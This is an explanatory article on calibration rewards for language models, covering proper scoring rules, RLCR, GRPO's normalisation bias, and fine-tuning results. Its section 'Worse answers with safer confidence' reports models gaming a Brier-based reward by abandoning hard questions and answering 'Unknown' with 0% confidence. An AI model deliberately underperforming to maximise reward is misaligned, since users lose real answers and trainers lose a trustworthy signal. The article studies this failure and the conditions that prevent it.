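A scoring rule turns a stated probability and an outcome into a score. It is proper if a forecaster who believes an event has probability p gets the best expected score by stating p. Some natural scoring rules are not proper, such as one that sets the penalty to the distance between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). For an event with a 70% chance, the average penalty is 0.42 for stating 70% but only 0.30 for stating 100%, so a forecaster scores better by exaggerating.

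Squaring the distance gives the Brier score, which is proper. If the stated confidence is q, the expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on q, and the one before it is zero only when q = p.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract this penalty from the usual reward for a right answer. They call the method RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). With z = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward and its average are

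R = z − (q − z)²

E[R] = p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)² = p² − (q − p)²

For any given answer, the model gets the highest average reward by stating q = p. That average is then p², which rises with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. In the composer example, 1791 has a 60% chance of being right and gives an average reward of 0.36 if the model states 60%, while a year with a 10% chance gives 0.01 if it states 10%.

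For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, the rewards are:

| Stated confidence | RLCR if right | RLCR if wrong | RLCR average | Average under a plain right-or-wrong reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 | 0.70 |

### RLCR in practice

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence between 0 and 1. In a second experiment, they trained the same model on 15,000 math problems.

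| Test | Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| HotpotQA | Plain reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Six unfamiliar tests | None | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Six unfamiliar tests | Plain reward | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Six unfamiliar tests | RLCR | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Math, after math training | Plain reward | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 |
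| Math, after math training | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 |

RLCR greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy, but its expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.21 on unfamiliar tests is still large. The plain reward lowered ECE on HotpotQA because accuracy rose so much, but it worsened calibration on the unfamiliar tests, where accuracy hardly changed.

Most of the improvement came from the reward. Without the written analysis, the RLCR model's ECE on HotpotQA was 0.09, while adding an analysis to the model trained with the plain reward lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. The benefit varied between models. Compared with the plain reward, RLCR cut ECE on HotpotQA from 0.38 to 0.09 for an OLMo 2 model but only from 0.36 to 0.23 for Qwen3-8B.

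All of these figures measure stated belief. There is some evidence that the model rewarded only for correctness had information that its stated confidence did not reflect. A separate 7-billion-parameter classifier, given that model's math solutions, predicted which were right with an AUROC of 0.78, and a linear probe on the model's activations reached 0.65, while the model's stated confidence did no better than chance. Damani and colleagues did not test whether RLCR changed the model's internal belief or only taught the model to report it.

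### How GRPO can undo a proper score

Damani and colleagues left out GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) showed that this division can make a model overconfident even when the reward is a proper scoring rule.

Researchers studied forecasts of chance events, where every forecast in a group faces the same outcome. Suppose an event has a 70% chance and a group's forecasts are scattered around 70%. If the event happens, the forecasts earn similar rewards. If it doesn't, the higher forecasts lose much more than the lower ones, so the rewards are more spread out. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards therefore shrinks the updates more when the event doesn't happen. Those are the updates that push forecasts down, so the model's forecasts drift upward.

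Let r(q, 1) and r(q, 0) be the rewards for forecasting q when the event does and doesn't happen, with group averages μ₁ and μ₀ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₀. In a large group, the expected advantage is approximately

A(q) ≈ p (r(q, 1) − μ₁)/σ₁ + (1 − p)(r(q, 0) − μ₀)/σ₀

Training then acts as if the event's probability were

p̃ = (p/σ₁) / (p/σ₁ + (1 − p)/σ₀)

With a Brier reward and forecasts close to 70%, σ₁ and σ₀ are in the ratio 0.3 to 0.7, so training pulls the forecasts toward p̃ = 84%. At 84%, the standard deviations are even more unequal, and the target moves to 93%. This continues until the forecasts reach the highest value available.

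The fix is to subtract the group's average reward without dividing by the standard deviation. In a group of G forecasts, the expected advantage is then (G − 1)/G times the true one, which changes the speed of learning but not its direction.

Bereket and Leskovec first tested this on artificial questions in 20 categories, each with its own rate of "yes" answers. Standard GRPO moved the forecasts to the lowest or highest available value, 1% or 99%, and ended with an ECE of 0.239, compared with 0.002 without the division. They then trained Qwen3-4B on results from real experiments to predict whether suppressing a gene would strongly affect a cell. ECE was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. Accuracy was almost the same in both versions, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem. These runs used a logarithmic score. Bereket and Leskovec calculated a similar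 bias for the Brier score but did not train a model with it.

With more than two possible outcomes, the distortion can sharpen a forecast, flatten it or shift it toward the wrong outcome. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) proved in *ALPHABET* that the division in effect divides each outcome's probability by the spread of rewards under that outcome. If two outcomes are equally likely but rewards vary twice as much under the second, training treats the first as about twice as likely. When they trained GLM-4.5-Air to forecast real events, the division made its forecasts too extreme and worsened the Brier and logarithmic scores, but had little effect on accuracy.

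The same bias could affect a model's confidence in its own answers. If every answer in a group names 1791, either all of them are right or all are wrong, like forecasts of a single event.

### Worse answers with safer confidence

A model can get a perfect Brier score by giving nonsense answers with 0% confidence, while a real attempt with a well-calibrated confidence of 70% has an average penalty of 0.21. When Damani and colleagues used the Brier score as the only reward, the model's accuracy fell to zero. Its expected calibration error (ECE) also fell to zero, which is perfect calibration by that measure.

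Adding a reward for right answers prevents this only if that reward is large enough. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out the condition in July 2026. Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer with stated confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. The model never gains by giving a worse answer if

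- f and g together form a proper scoring rule, with f never falling and g never rising as confidence increases; and
- at a confidence close to zero, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one, so f(0) ≥ g(0).

The second requirement follows from the average reward for an honest report, V(p) = p f(p) + (1 − p) g(p). Under a proper score, the slope of V is f(p) − g(p). This difference is smallest at p = 0, so if f(0) ≥ g(0), V never falls as the answer becomes more likely to be correct.

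If the Brier penalty has weight k, a calibrated model with probability p of being right has an expected reward of V(p) = p − kp(1 − p). With k = 1, the RLCR reward, this is p². With k = 2, it is p(2p − 1), which is negative for any p below 50%. A model with a 30% chance of being right would then get −0.12 on average by giving its best answer with 30% confidence, and zero by giving an answer it knows to be wrong with 0% confidence. With a logarithmic penalty of weight 1, the deliberately wrong answer has the higher expected reward when p is below about 65%.

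Tan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with these rewards on a version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs. The table gives its accuracy by difficulty:

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR (k = 1) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Brier penalty doubled (k = 2) | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

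Compared with the plain reward, the doubled penalty lowered accuracy by 16% on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. This matches the theory, which predicts that the model will give up on the questions it is least likely to answer correctly. In some runs, the model ended up giving answers such as "Unknown" with 0% confidence.

A reward that breaks the condition doesn't always cause harm. The doubled penalty barely affected accuracy on one set of math problems but reduced it to almost zero on a harder set. Damani and colleagues also tried a logarithmic penalty on HotpotQA, and accuracy fell only to 59.5%.

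Meeting the condition also doesn't guarantee that accuracy will hold up. Under one reward that met it, accuracy on easy problems in the harder math set was 33%, compared with 53% under the plain reward. The condition ensures that a better answer earns more, but the difference can be tiny. Raising the chance of being right from 10% to 20% adds 0.10 to the plain reward, 0.03 to RLCR's, and less than 0.02 to the reward that resulted in 33% accuracy. This weak incentive to improve on hard problems may explain the lower accuracy.

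### Confidence values that the model rarely states

Reinforcement learning can reinforce only the confidence values a model produces. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled answers from three models and found that fewer than 5% came with a confidence below 0.5. They proved that the average training signal for a confidence value is proportional to how often the model states it. If a model states 30% once in 1,000 answers, that value appears in only about 3% of groups of 32 answers, even if it would earn a much higher reward than the usual 95%.

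Training Qwen3-8B with RLCR lowered ECE but did not raise AUROC. The model had shifted its confidence between a few high values without learning which answers to doubt. Between an easier and a harder math test, its accuracy fell by 39.1% but its average confidence fell by only 9.7%. The version of GRPO described in the paper divides by the standard deviation, which may have contributed to the problem, but the confidence values were already concentrated before training.

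The proposed remedy is to fine-tune the model on a wider range of confidence values before reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times, and the target confidence for each answer is the average of the model's success rate on that question and the answer's score (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 60% of the answers are right, the target is 0.8 for right answers and 0.3 for wrong ones, so the average target is still 0.6. The model learns to state these targets for all its answers but learns the reasoning only from the right ones. Across 16 tests, this improved calibration and discrimination for five reinforcement learning methods, while accuracy stayed similar.

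Other methods avoid sampling the confidence. *ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned models on the average Brier penalty over all the percentages they could have stated, weighted by the probability of each, so even rarely stated values contributed to training. Average ECE over five tests fell from 0.28 to 0.11 for a Llama model, but only from 0.38 to 0.29 for a Qwen model. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reserved two special tokens and trained the model so that their relative probability matched its chance of being right. Training shapes this confidence directly, so it is no more an independent measure of the model's internal belief than a stated percentage is.

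### Supervised training after reinforcement learning

In March 2026, *Know When You're Wrong* reported that a round of supervised fine-tuning, partly on a model's own outputs, cut the average ECE of Qwen3-4B from 0.163 to 0.034 on seven tests. The first figure is for the model as its developers released it, after they had finished their own reinforcement learning. The second is for the same model after 1,600 steps of fine-tuning. Two other versions, also trained from the released model on the same tasks, provide a comparison:

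| Version of Qwen3-4B | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| After more GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

The paper describes the fine-tuning as restoring calibration, but it includes no measurement from before the developers' reinforcement learning, so the results show that calibration improved but not that it returned to an earlier level. The paper also says that GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable, but compared with the released model, both lowered ECE, mainly because accuracy rose, and only DPO lowered AUROC.

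These tests measured confidence as the probability the model gave to its chosen option or, for open questions, the probability it gave to "Yes" when asked whether its answer was correct. This measure is close to P(True), so the improvement goes beyond the wording of the answers. But the training data included the same yes-or-no question, so the improvement is weaker evidence of a change in internal belief.

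Fine-tuning on the model's own outputs mainly protected its accuracy. Fine-tuning on the solutions supplied with a set of grade-school math problems lowered accuracy on that test from 92.5% to 83.1%, probably because their style differed from the model's. Fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions instead raised accuracy from 92.5% to 94.6%.

The improvement in calibration depended on labels from outside the model. For the multiple-choice tests, the labels came from the datasets. For open questions, the training data included both right and wrong answers by the model, each with the correct "Yes" or "No" according to an answer key. Suppose 60% of a certain kind of answer is right. If the model gives "Yes" a probability of q, the average training loss is

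−0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q)

This is the logarithmic score, a proper scoring rule, and it is lowest at q = 0.6. GRPO on the same question used a right-or-wrong reward, which pushes the probability of "Yes" toward 100%.

The effect was clearest on trivia questions. The study sorted the model's answers into ten groups by confidence. In the released model, answers in the fifth group were right 45% of the time, but their average confidence was 100%. After supervised fine-tuning, answers in the fifth group were right 44% of the time, with an average confidence of 46%. If the data had contained only right answers, "Yes" would always have been the correct verdict, and the same training would have taught the model to approve everything it wrote. The study tested the model only on the kinds of questions used in training, so it doesn't show whether the calibration carries over to other kinds.

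### When the labels come from a model

All of these methods compare confidence with something outside the model, such as an answer key, an experiment or a real event. Even recalibration by matching entropy, which needs no labels in later rounds, starts from a model calibrated with labels. A retraining loop also has to repeat the comparison for each new model. If one model is right 70% of the time on some kind of question and its successor is right 85% of the time, training the successor on saved answers that state 70% confidence would make it underconfident. None of these studies trained a successor on the calibrated outputs.

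The RLCR proof holds for any signal z that is either 1 or 0, whether or not it tracks the truth. The model earns the most reward by stating the probability that z is 1. If z recorded whether a customer was satisfied, the model would learn to predict satisfaction.

With a checker that makes mistakes, the best confidence to state is

q = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

where TPR and FPR are the shares of right and wrong answers it accepts. If the checker accepts every right answer and 70% of wrong ones, a model that is right 60% of the time earns the most by stating 88%. Such a checker would still improve the model's accuracy while making it severely overconfident.

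When the labels come from the model's own majority votes, the reward favors confidence that an answer will match the majority. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes label error caused by chance variation in a limited number of votes from error caused by bias in the answer that most of the model's samples favor. Taking more votes reduces the chance variation but not the bias.

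In the composer example, a model that gives 1791 a probability of 60% has about a 98% chance of naming that year in most of 101 samples. A proper scoring rule based on those majority votes trains it to state 98% confidence instead of 60%. As the model's answers become more uniform, that figure approaches 100%, whether or not the year is right.
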